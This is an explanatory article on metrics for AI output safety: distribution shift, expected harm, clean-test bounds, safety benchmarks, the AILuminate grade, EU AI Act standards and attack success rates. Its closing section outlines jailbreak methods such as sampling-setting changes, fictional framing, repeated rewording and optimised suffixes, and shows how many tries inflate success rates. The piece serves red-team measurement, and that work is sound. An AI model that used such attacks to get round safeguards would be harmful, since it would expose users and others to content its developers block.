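# Metrics for the safety of model outputs under distribution shift and in high-stakes decisions

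## What a safety metric has to measure

A safety metric for an AI system is a rule that turns the system's observed outputs, or their consequences, into a number that expresses how safe the system is. An output is anything the model produces, such as an answer to a patient, a treatment recommendation, a hospital alarm, or an action like braking a car. Developers compute safety metrics before they release a model, hospitals use them to decide whether to buy or keep one, and regulators use them to decide what to allow. No single metric is standard. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that most report little more than the share of outputs that passed or failed. That share can be badly misleading when people use a model differently than its testers did, or when one bad output can kill someone.

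### Failure rate, exposure and severity

The failure rate is the share of outputs in a stated set that count as unsafe under a stated criterion, so a developer could report quite different rates from the same outputs by changing the criterion. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) covers 9,000 outputs per model, drawn from 90 prompts, and computes the rate under three definitions: harmful answers only; harmful answers plus any other failure to refuse; and both of those plus gibberish. Drawing on safety engineering, Khlaaf (2023) cautions in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still hurt people. The criterion therefore has to be based on harms rather than departures from the specification.

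Two more quantities connect a failure rate to the world. Exposure is how often a given kind of situation occurs in real use, and severity is how bad the harm is if the failure takes effect. Divide all use into kinds of situation, and the expected harm of one output is a sum over them:

expected harm = Σ (exposure × failure probability × severity)

Exposure here is a share of all outputs, so multiplying the sum by the number of outputs gives the total expected harm. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the same three factors and note that benchmarks supply only the failure rate, so the other two must come from elsewhere.

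They also try the calculation on conversations between chatbots and American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave substandard responses 12.5% of the time. But they put OpenAI's share of the relevant use at 59% and Anthropic's at 3%, and the "potential-harm burden" of the OpenAI model came out about 14 times as large. These figures rest on assumed usage and are not counts of injured teenagers, but they show that two models with the same failure rate can differ greatly in potential harm when one is used much more.

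A reader of any such number also needs to know its estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines a disclosure by Anthropic about its older Claude 2 model. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts (1.2%). But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the published figures. That rate is closer to what users would want to know, since they receive individual responses.

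### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. A chatbot that answers medical questions can face at least three kinds of shift.

Inputs in use can differ from those in testing, because testers tend to write complete, orderly case descriptions and patients leave things out. Statisticians call this covariate shift, since the correct advice for a given description stays the same. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three models from 2024, then had members of the British public work through the same scenarios with a model's help. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants they named one in only 66% to 73%, and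 the participants' own final answers included one in less than 34.5%. More of the loss therefore came from what participants did with the replies than from what they typed.

Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, but the finding relevant to metrics concerns validity, the degree to which a number measures what its users think it measures. Bean and colleagues also scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it had a success rate below 20%.

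Label shift occurs when the prevalence of a condition changes but patients who have it describe it just as before. Suppose a cough with fever is four times as common among people with some infection as among people without it. If 2% of users have the infection, a user with those symptoms has a 7.5% probability of having it. If an outbreak raises the share of infected users to 20%, that probability rises to 50%. A chatbot that still quotes 7.5% has lost its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Other measures of quality can stay the same when this happens. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to separate high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as before, but their stated risks drifted away from the observed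 outcomes, which a hospital that checked only the separation would have missed.

Finally, the right answer can change (concept shift), for instance when a new guideline withdraws a treatment. The test's answer key then goes out of date along with the model, and the test will mark the old advice as correct. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 medical questions on which the consensus had changed, and found that all eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge.

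Giving a model evidence from an updated guideline does not ensure that it applies the update fully. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers but fully applied it in 77.9%. Two clinicians who checked a sample of answers judged 61 of the 144 incompletely updated ones to be clinically wrong, so some of the shortfall is harmless.

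A failure rate can also change when the mix of questions changes, even if the model handles each question the same way. Suppose the chatbot fails on 0.1% of routine questions and 5% of emergencies. If emergencies make up 1% of the test but 10% of real use, the overall failure rate is about 0.15% on the test and 0.59% in real use.

| Question | Failure rate | Share of test | Adds to test rate | Share of use | Adds to rate in use |
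|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1% | 99% | 0.099% | 90% | 0.090% |
| Emergency | 5% | 1% | 0.050% | 10% | 0.500% |
| All | | 100% | 0.149% | 100% | 0.590% |

The rate nearly quadruples although the model has not changed. A hospital that knows both rates can calculate its overall rate in advance from its own share of emergencies, which is a good reason for developers to publish rates by situation. The calculation works only while the 0.1% and 5% rates hold, and they will change if patients write differently or a guideline is revised. The hospital may not notice the change. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that cases in clinical use arrive without verified answers, which makes performance difficult or even impossible to assess.

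### What high stakes add

In high-stakes use, some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose, for illustration, that missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. A chatbot that minimises expected harm should then send people to hospital once the chance of an emergency passes about 1%. Close to that threshold, about 99 of every 100 people it sends will not have an emergency. A metric that counts all errors equally will rank it below a chatbot that sends fewer people but does more harm.

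With the same ratio, two chatbots with identical failure rates can cause different amounts of harm. Each gives 100 bad answers in 100,000, a rate of 0.1%. The first chatbot's errors all send people to the hospital needlessly, with a severity of 1 each, for a total harm of 100. The second makes 90 such errors and misses 10 emergencies, with a severity of 100 each, for a total harm of 90 + 10 × 100 = 1,090.

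Averages can hide this sort of harm. In the test from the table, emergencies account for a third of the failures, but for 98% of the expected harm if a failure in an emergency is weighted 100 times as heavily as any other. Multiplying the overall failure rate by the average severity of the situations would underestimate the harm by a factor of about 17, because this model fails most often where failure is most harmful. The formula therefore has to multiply the terms for each situation before adding across situations.

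Rare, very large losses cause a similar error. In a deliberately rough illustration, Yu and colleagues estimate that a medium-sized chatbot service might owe about $10,000 a year in copyright damages. For severity they use a typical court award of $31,591, the mean on a logarithmic scale. Awards vary widely, with an upper cut-point of $2.9 million in their data. Calculating expected harm requires the ordinary average. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, that average is about 13 times the figure used, and the yearly estimate rises in proportion.

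Some harm is also irreversible. A person who stays at home with a heart attack after poor advice may die before they can ask again, yet in an average, enough good advice about rashes could offset that death. Safety engineers guard against this by rating each hazard separately by likelihood and severity. Khlaaf uses five levels of frequency, from improbable to frequent, and four of severity, the worst of which covers death, permanent total disability and irreversible environmental damage. Assessors decide how much risk is tolerable and require changes until no hazard exceeds that level. They need both measures because a frequent nuisance may matter less than a remote chance of a death, and a terrible outcome may be too improbable to act on. The assessment holds only for stated operating conditions, so finding a self-driving system fit for a highway in clear weather does not make it fit for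 city streets. Khlaaf concedes that nobody yet has a settled way to find the likelihoods for machine-learning systems, which is a large gap in the method.

The severity weights are partly value judgements. Suppose another chatbot sends 500 people to hospital needlessly but misses no emergencies. The second chatbot above is safer than this one if a missed emergency counts for less than 41 needless trips, and more dangerous if it counts for more. Data on deaths, costs and waiting times can inform the choice of weight, but someone still has to choose. In their study of teenagers, Yu and colleagues had experts convert a four-step clinical scale into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the top step counts two and a half times as much as the one below it. Other experts might have picked other numbers. "Safe" means that someone finds the remaining risk acceptable, and a metric is easier to challenge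 when its designers state who that is.

### What a clean test leaves open

Grave harms call for very low failure rates, and testing is a slow way to demonstrate one. Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

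p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

If a model passes n tests without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when they reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and would fail 3,000 times a day if it gave a million answers daily.

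The bound depends heavily on the prompts being independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the next. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to roughly 290 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1%.

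The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If 1% of those 1,000 questions were emergencies, the model has passed only ten emergency questions. A chatbot that fails on 5% of emergencies would pass all ten 60% of the time, and the exact upper bound for the model's failure rate on emergencies is 26%. The model would have to pass about 1,000 emergency questions without a failure to bring that bound down to 0.3%.

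The amount of testing needed depends on the stakes. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially thinks two failure rates are equally likely, one double the other. If the higher rate is 1%, the regulator needs 915 tests without a failure before approving the model, compared with 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Real tests usually turn up some failures, and testers then want to know how likely the system is to fail in a way they have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on that probability, which testers can update as results come in. They can stop testing once the bound drops below a threshold they set beforehand, though the bound again holds only for inputs like those in the test.

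An upper bound on a risk is a poor best estimate of it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, describes a hospital that put 100 low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds and saw no cardiac arrests. The rule of three (3/n) gives an upper bound of 3%, while the paper's formula for a best estimate, 2/(5n) when there are no events, gives 0.4%. Multiplying upper bounds together in an expected-harm calculation compounds the overestimate, and relying on them may lead someone to reject the safer of two options because it has the shorter record. Drug regulators' guidance also uses 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects that surfaced only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this method can overstate how common a side effect is when no trial participant had it.

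## Safety benchmarks, an industry grade and a legal duty to measure

Most published safety figures for AI models come from benchmarks, which are sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers have written hundreds of them without agreeing on what to measure. An industry consortium, MLCommons, has tried to resolve this with a common grade for chatbots, and European law will require measurement of high-risk systems. Neither has yet produced a metric that everyone uses.

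### What 210 benchmarks count

Yu and colleagues collected their 210 benchmarks from the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and from preprints. They searched for papers that combined "benchmark" with a word such as safety, bias or privacy, recorded how each one defined and scored risk, and had another author check the entries. They stopped finding new practices after about 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to make sure. This method is good for finding the range of practices but weaker for estimating how common each one is, because the benchmarks are not a random sample. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as indicative. Most counts are lopsided enough that modest errors would not matter.

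| Practice | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed, predefined set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Test only known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on a pass/fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Use single exchanges (one prompt, one response) | 143 | 68% |
| Base definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
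| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Safety benchmarks almost never test for distribution shift. Yu and colleagues class it among the risks that researchers understand well but safety tests overlook, and only five benchmarks fall into that class. One of them, the driving benchmark CARNOVEL, treats a system's failure in unfamiliar scenes as a safety problem, not just poor performance. The benchmarks' reliance on single exchanges makes the gap worse, because a test with one prompt and one response cannot detect the kind of losses in conversation that the British study of medical advice found.

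Of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, 22 base their grades on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason for them. Even a well-justified scale from 1 to 5 may only rank harms. Unless its designers also state how much worse a 5 is than a 4, nobody can meaningfully average the scores or multiply them by a probability. Toxicity scores have the same problem. Yu and colleagues point out that cutting a score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

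With so few shared definitions, two benchmarks can both report a "safety" score and measure different things. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) scored the same 54 outputs in two ways. Of these, 36 completed the task and 46 complied with the stated policy, so the pass rate is either 67% or 85%. This was a small pilot with 18 test items and the author's own labels, but the problem does not depend on the sample size. Benchmarks also differ in which risks they cover. AIR 2024 takes its list of risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its designers compared three other benchmarks with that list, and the broadest covered 71% of it. Attack success rates, the usual score in tests of deliberate misuse, are just as hard to compare.

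### Weighting failures by what people ask

A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts about self-harm and sexual content treats the two as equally common, which they are not. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real chats

The refusal rate comes from AIR 2024 and the prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT exchanges. The result estimates the share of all queries in which a user asks for something in the category and the model fails to refuse. Yu and colleagues calculate it in four categories for Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku model, but two of their printed results do not follow from the formula.

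| Category | Printed refusal rate | Prevalence | Result of the formula | Printed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate/toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence/extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.15 × 10⁻² |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

The paper's appendix gives a refusal rate of 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence, so the table apparently swaps both the refusal rates and the results for these two categories. With the appendix's rates, the model fails to refuse violent or extremist requests in about one query in 830 and sexual ones in about one in 87. Sexual content is then the more frequent failure by a factor of almost ten, whereas the printed table shows violence as more frequent by the same factor.

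Correcting for prevalence can also change which model looks safer. Yu and colleagues write that the correction preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a single category but not necessarily for the total across categories. When the four categories are weighted equally, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85% of the test prompts and Meta's Llama 3 8B refuses 83%. When they are weighted by prevalence, Opus fails on about 2.0% of queries and Llama on about 1.4%, because Opus refuses fewer sexual requests, which dominate real use.

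Whether this makes Llama safer depends on severity, which the formula leaves out. For Claude 3 Haiku, a self-harm failure would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as a sexual-content failure for the two categories to contribute equally to expected harm. Some people would accept that ratio if the self-harm response encouraged suicide, but not if it were merely clumsy. A metric that corrects only for exposure will mostly track the categories users ask for most.

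The formula's inputs also have problems. AIR 2024 distinguishes refusals, ambiguous responses and harmful compliance, but its refusal rate counts only clear refusals, so the formula treats every ambiguous response as a failure. It would also credit a model for flatly refusing to talk to someone in distress. The formula assumes that real requests in a category resemble the test prompts, but many real sexual requests may be for ordinary fiction, which some developers allow. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample of users. The numbers still show, as they intended, that even rough prevalence data can change the interpretation of a benchmark.

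Yu and colleagues' copyright estimate multiplies a longer chain of factors and shows how much one weak input can matter. Their example service has 1,000 daily users who send about 3.65 million queries a year. If 1% of queries are attempts to get around the model's safeguards and 0.6% of those extract protected material, there are about 220 failures a year. Yu and colleagues assume that 0.2% of failures lead to a lawsuit, which implies a lawsuit roughly every two years for a very small service. But the 0.2% is the number of American copyright suits divided by the number of takedown notices, and most failures in a private chat would never prompt a notice. If one failure in 1,000 did, the expected cost would fall from around $14,000 a year to $14. As the previous section explained, the typical award used in the calculation is too low as an average, which understates the cost, but the lawsuit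 rate probably overstates it by more.

Yu and colleagues also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin. This makes sense when the test is easier than real use. But many safety benchmarks consist largely of hostile prompts that ordinary users seldom write, so the failure rate in use could be far lower than the benchmark's. A developer has to know how the test differs from real use before deciding whether to adjust the rate up or down.

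### A model's burden and its market share

The same paper's study of American teenagers adds severity. Its authors wrote mental-health scenarios, some with direct disclosures and others with hints, role-play or several turns of conversation, and ran them on the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Another language model rated the responses on five skills from a scale for youth therapists, such as building trust and responding to the teenager's concerns. On a sample of 30 items it agreed exactly with an expert 77% of the time. Yu and colleagues then calculated, for each model and type of problem:

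burden = teenage users × conversations per month × platform's share × prevalence of the problem × average (severity × shortfall in skill)

The number of users, 5.4 million, comes from a survey-based estimate, and the monthly frequency is an assumption. These two factors and the prevalence are the same for every model, so differences between models depend only on platform share and the final average.

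In the suicide-attempt scenarios, OpenAI's burden is 14 times Anthropic's, but its share of use is about 20 times as large. Its burden relative to use is therefore about 30% lower, which must reflect the quality of the responses. The two models can differ in this way despite having the same failure rate, because that rate counts how many responses fall below the "Good" level and the burden measures how far short they fall. If every teenager in the calculation moved from ChatGPT to Claude, the burden of those conversations would rise by about 40%. This difference could easily be an artefact of the rating model or the choice of scenarios, so it would be unwise to conclude that Claude is worse. It still counts against using the 14-fold difference in burden to compare how harmful the models are.

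The burden thus mostly reflects market share. A regulator with limited staff might reasonably use it, since an improvement to ChatGPT would reach about 20 times as many of these conversations as an improvement to Claude. A parent or school choosing a chatbot should leave out the platform share. A dangerous product with few users could also have a low burden. A chatbot with 0.1% of the market whose responses fell short ten times as badly as Claude's would have a third of Claude's burden.

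Yu and colleagues present the burden as a tool for setting priorities, but even for that purpose the Gemini figures need checking. If ChatGPT's 59% share corresponds to the 46,200 monthly interactions in their results, Gemini's 10% share would be at most about 7,800 in this category, but they list 14,000. Gemini's reported burden, seven times Claude's, may therefore be nearly double the correct figure.

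### AILuminate, an industry grade

MLCommons launched AILuminate in December 2024 as a common test for general-purpose chatbots. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) lists Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven among the universities involved, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the companies. Some of the firms that helped write the test also sell models it can grade. Their involvement brings in expertise and makes adoption more likely, but it is also a conflict of interest. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present the test as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark of its kind.

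The test covers 12 categories of hazard. Each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 for the official test, which are kept private to make it harder for developers to train a model on them. The system responds once to each prompt. A set of language models tuned for this task then decides whether each response violates a written standard, and the share of violations determines one of five grades. The top grade has an absolute threshold, while MLCommons defines the others relative to reference systems, drawing on two "accessible" models. The last column below assumes, for illustration, a reference system that violates the standard on 2% of prompts.

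| Grade | Rule for the share of violating responses | With a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% |

An advantage of a relative grade is that it can remain accurate even when the judging models miss violations. If they miss a fifth of the violations from every system, the ratio to the reference stays the same, and so does the grade. Judges that miss more violations from one system than from another would still distort it. The disadvantage is that the grade's meaning changes when the reference changes. Suppose a chatbot violates the standard on 0.9% of prompts and earns a "Very Good". If MLCommons later adopted a better reference with a violation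 rate of 1%, the same chatbot would drop to "Good", although its users would be exactly as safe as before. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states that a good grade means a risk as low as or lower than that of accessible models today, and does not mean "risk free".

The "Excellent" grade doesn't depend on the moving reference, but it has the sample-size problem described in the previous section. On 12,000 prompts, 0.1% is 12 violations, but a system could have at most six to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 0.1%, assuming independent prompts and a perfect judge. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately. If the prompts are spread evenly, each hazard has 1,000, and a system with no violations for a hazard still has an upper bound of 0.3%, three times the threshold.

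AILuminate's overall grade also doesn't account for severity or exposure. A defamatory response counts as much as one that encourages suicide, and the mix of prompts reflects the test's design rather than what people ask. The grades for individual hazards help somewhat, since a school can look at self-harm and ignore copyright. MLCommons lists the use of artificial prompts and single exchanges, along with "substantial uncertainty", among the benchmark's limitations.

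AILuminate has changed only incrementally since its launch. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes version 1.1, which still covers only single exchanges. A companion test for jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, is a draft numbered 0.5. Its results cover only models with downloadable weights, and MLCommons does not name the models. The test measures how much worse a system does under attack than without one. Readers would also need the violation rates with and without the attack, since a rise from 1% to 6% and a rise from 10% to 15% are both five points. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, a separate group is working on a standard for agents, models that take actions on a user's behalf.

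Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that several leading models earned grades of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, and that safety fell for every model tested with jailbreaks. These results help track the industry, but a hospital could not infer from them how often a particular chatbot would mislead its patients.

### Article 15 and its missing standards

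European law requires measurement but does not prescribe a metric. *Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Under the European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's preamble, what is appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article comes closest to addressing distribution shift when it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment.

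A provider could choose a metric that hides dangerous errors. If 1% of a clinic's patients have an emergency, a system that sorts patients and never reports an emergency is right 99% of the time, and its provider could declare an accuracy of 99%. A regulator could object that this is not a "relevant" metric and ask for the share of emergencies the system catches, but Article 15 does not specify which metric is relevant here. It instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Similarly, the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* published in 2023 by NIST, the American standards agency, and cited by Yu and colleagues, defines risk by likelihood and consequences but does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable.

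In Europe, technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows a "harmonised" (officially recognised) standard can presume it complies with the parts of the law that standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness, on which it has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards. The work is late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed the quality management standard as published but those for risk management, data quality and cybersecurity as still in development.

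The standards most relevant to a safety metric have been slow to develop. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, dates a joint draft on accuracy and robustness to May 2025. DIN now has a separate accuracy project that began on 4 August 2026, and its entry for robustness carries the same date. This looks like a split of the existing work rather than a new start, but it came only months before the target date. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a non-binding guide to robustness for use until the standards are approved.

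A finished accuracy standard may still leave the hardest choices open. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as not specific to any sector. Such a standard can specify how providers should select and report a metric, but it is unlikely to set the share of emergencies that a medical system may miss. Whoever sets limits like that will make the value judgements about severity described in the previous section. The public therefore has an interest in how the standards are written. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

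The delay has also moved the law. Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and gave the late standards as one of the reasons. As of December 2026, these dates hold:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Article 15 applies from |
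|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed purposes | Employment, education, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by product-safety law | Medical devices, aviation equipment | 2 August 2028 |

The examples come from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. Besides the postponement, the Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 for products where sector law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. A hospital therefore cannot yet be sure that Article 15 will apply in full to the medical AI it buys.

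The legal duty also has a gap under distribution shift. Systems that reach the market before a cut-off date have a grace period, and providers can keep selling further units of the same model without new obligations unless they significantly change its design. A new patient population or a revised guideline can make a system less safe without any change to its design, so neither on its own ends the exemption.

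### The case for an imperfect yardstick

A common metric is useful even before these problems are solved. Without one, buyers would face 210 benchmarks and developers could quote the ones on which they score well. If two chatbots take the same test, with private prompts and a single scoring rule, a large difference in their scores probably reflects a real difference between them. A shared test also lets people follow progress over time, provided the prompts and the judge stay the same or the organisers rescore older systems. Camille François of Columbia University, quoted by insideHPC, made this case for AILuminate, calling it a "shared foundation" for a fractured field.

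A more fundamental objection, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the safety researcher Roel Dobbe, is that AI failures arise from the interaction of people, software and institutions, so multiplying probabilities by severities gives false assurance. They reply that nuclear power and aviation face the same difficulty, and that engineers there use risk estimates, alongside other methods, to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. This seems right, but those industries can check their estimates against long records of accidents and component failures, while the exposure figures for chatbots are mostly guesses.

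The more practical worry is that developers will optimise for a shared score. They can tune their models on AILuminate's 12,000 public prompts, and a model trained to do well on single exchanges may be no better in a long conversation. Many people will also see a "Very Good" grade in a sales brochure without ever reading the benchmark's limitations. Yu and colleagues see a precedent in fairness metrics, which suited researchers, companies and the media because they were easy to read, but narrowed the debate to what they could measure.

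Much of this damage comes from compressing the results into a grade. In the example with a 2% reference, "Very Good" covers both a chatbot that violates the standard on 0.2% of prompts and one that does so on 0.9%. If MLCommons published the number of violations for each hazard, with the test version and a margin of error, a school and a regulator could apply different exposure estimates and severity weights to the same measurements. European standards for medical systems could likewise require failure rates for each kind of patient and error instead of a single accuracy figure.

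## Attack success rate: one name for several quantities

To test a model, red-teamers attack it by trying to make it do something its developer forbids, such as helping to build a phishing site. Their usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which they got the model to comply. A judge, usually another model but sometimes a person, decides whether it complied. Researchers use the rate to claim that one model is safer than another, that a new safeguard works, or that one attack is stronger than the rest. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) that published rates often cannot support such claims because they measure different things under one name.

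The name is misleading because testers usually report the share of goals they achieve, not the share of attacks that succeed, and they may attack each goal many times. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten goals and succeeds once with each, 1% of the attacks have succeeded, but the attack success rate is 100%.

### What two rates need in common

Chouldechova and colleagues start from the threat model, which in computer security describes whom and what a system must withstand. Theirs has three parts, each with a stand-in that testers can run.

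| Part of the threat model | What it specifies | Stand-in in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Which responses count as undesirable | The judge |
| Distribution of goals | Which harmful requests matter, and how common each is | The set of test prompts |
| Conditions | The attacker's resources, information and constraints | The attack procedure and the model's settings |

Testers also need a rule for combining several attempts at a goal into one verdict. Together, these choices define the estimand, which is the probability that an attack succeeds for a goal drawn from the distribution. The goals are attackers' goals, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of users receive harmful responses.

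For two rates to be comparable, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, their estimands must be comparable and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. They illustrate the first condition with a drug trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would not show which drug is better, even if the trial enrolled more patients. They found that similar comparisons are common in red teaming.

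### One try against 392

Their main example is an attack from Huang and colleagues (2023) that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. Huang's group reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an established attack that adds a computed string of characters to the request.

The two figures come from different procedures. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and took eight responses under each, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and only that one was judged. For GCG, they optimized the added string for 500 steps and then took a single response. The 0.89 therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds.

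If each response to a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being a success for the attacker, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. A weak attack can score higher than a strong one if it gets enough tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 of its intermediate strings worked.

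Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model A has a 1% chance per try of complying with each harmful request, while model B has a 20% chance per try on one request in ten and never complies with the rest.

| Tries per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% |
| 392 | 98% | 10% |

Model B looks twice as dangerous as model A with one try, but with 392 tries model A fails on nearly everything. A developer worried about people who ask once should use the first row, and one worried about a patient attacker who wants instructions for a weapon should use the last. Both rows contain valid attack success rates, but comparing rates across rows is meaningless.

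Chouldechova and colleagues reran Huang and colleagues' experiment on two Llama 2 models, taking 49 responses under each setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed at about 0.2 under almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings made responses more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none. Over 49 responses, a 5% chance per response becomes a 92% chance of at least one success. Most of the effect came from combining random responses with many tries, whereas Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable.

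In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that changing the procedure can reverse a ranking of attacks. They tested two attacks on Vicuna, another older model, with 50 harmful requests. One attack wraps the request in a fictional story, and the other rewords it repeatedly.

| Procedure | Story attack | Rewording attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one response for the story, up to 25 for rewording | 32% | 64% |
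| Revised: up to five responses for each | 66% | 16% |

The revision also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the fall in its success rate came from having fewer responses. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so the exact gaps might change if someone did. Still, anyone choosing an attack for safety testing would have picked a different one depending on whether they used the first row or the second.

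### Plain repetition as a baseline

Extra tries raise the attack success rate on their own, so an attack's method should get credit only if it succeeds more often than repeating the unmodified request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models and allowed about 50 tries per request, but their baseline was a single response to each unmodified request. That baseline succeeded for 31% of requests on Llama 2 7B.

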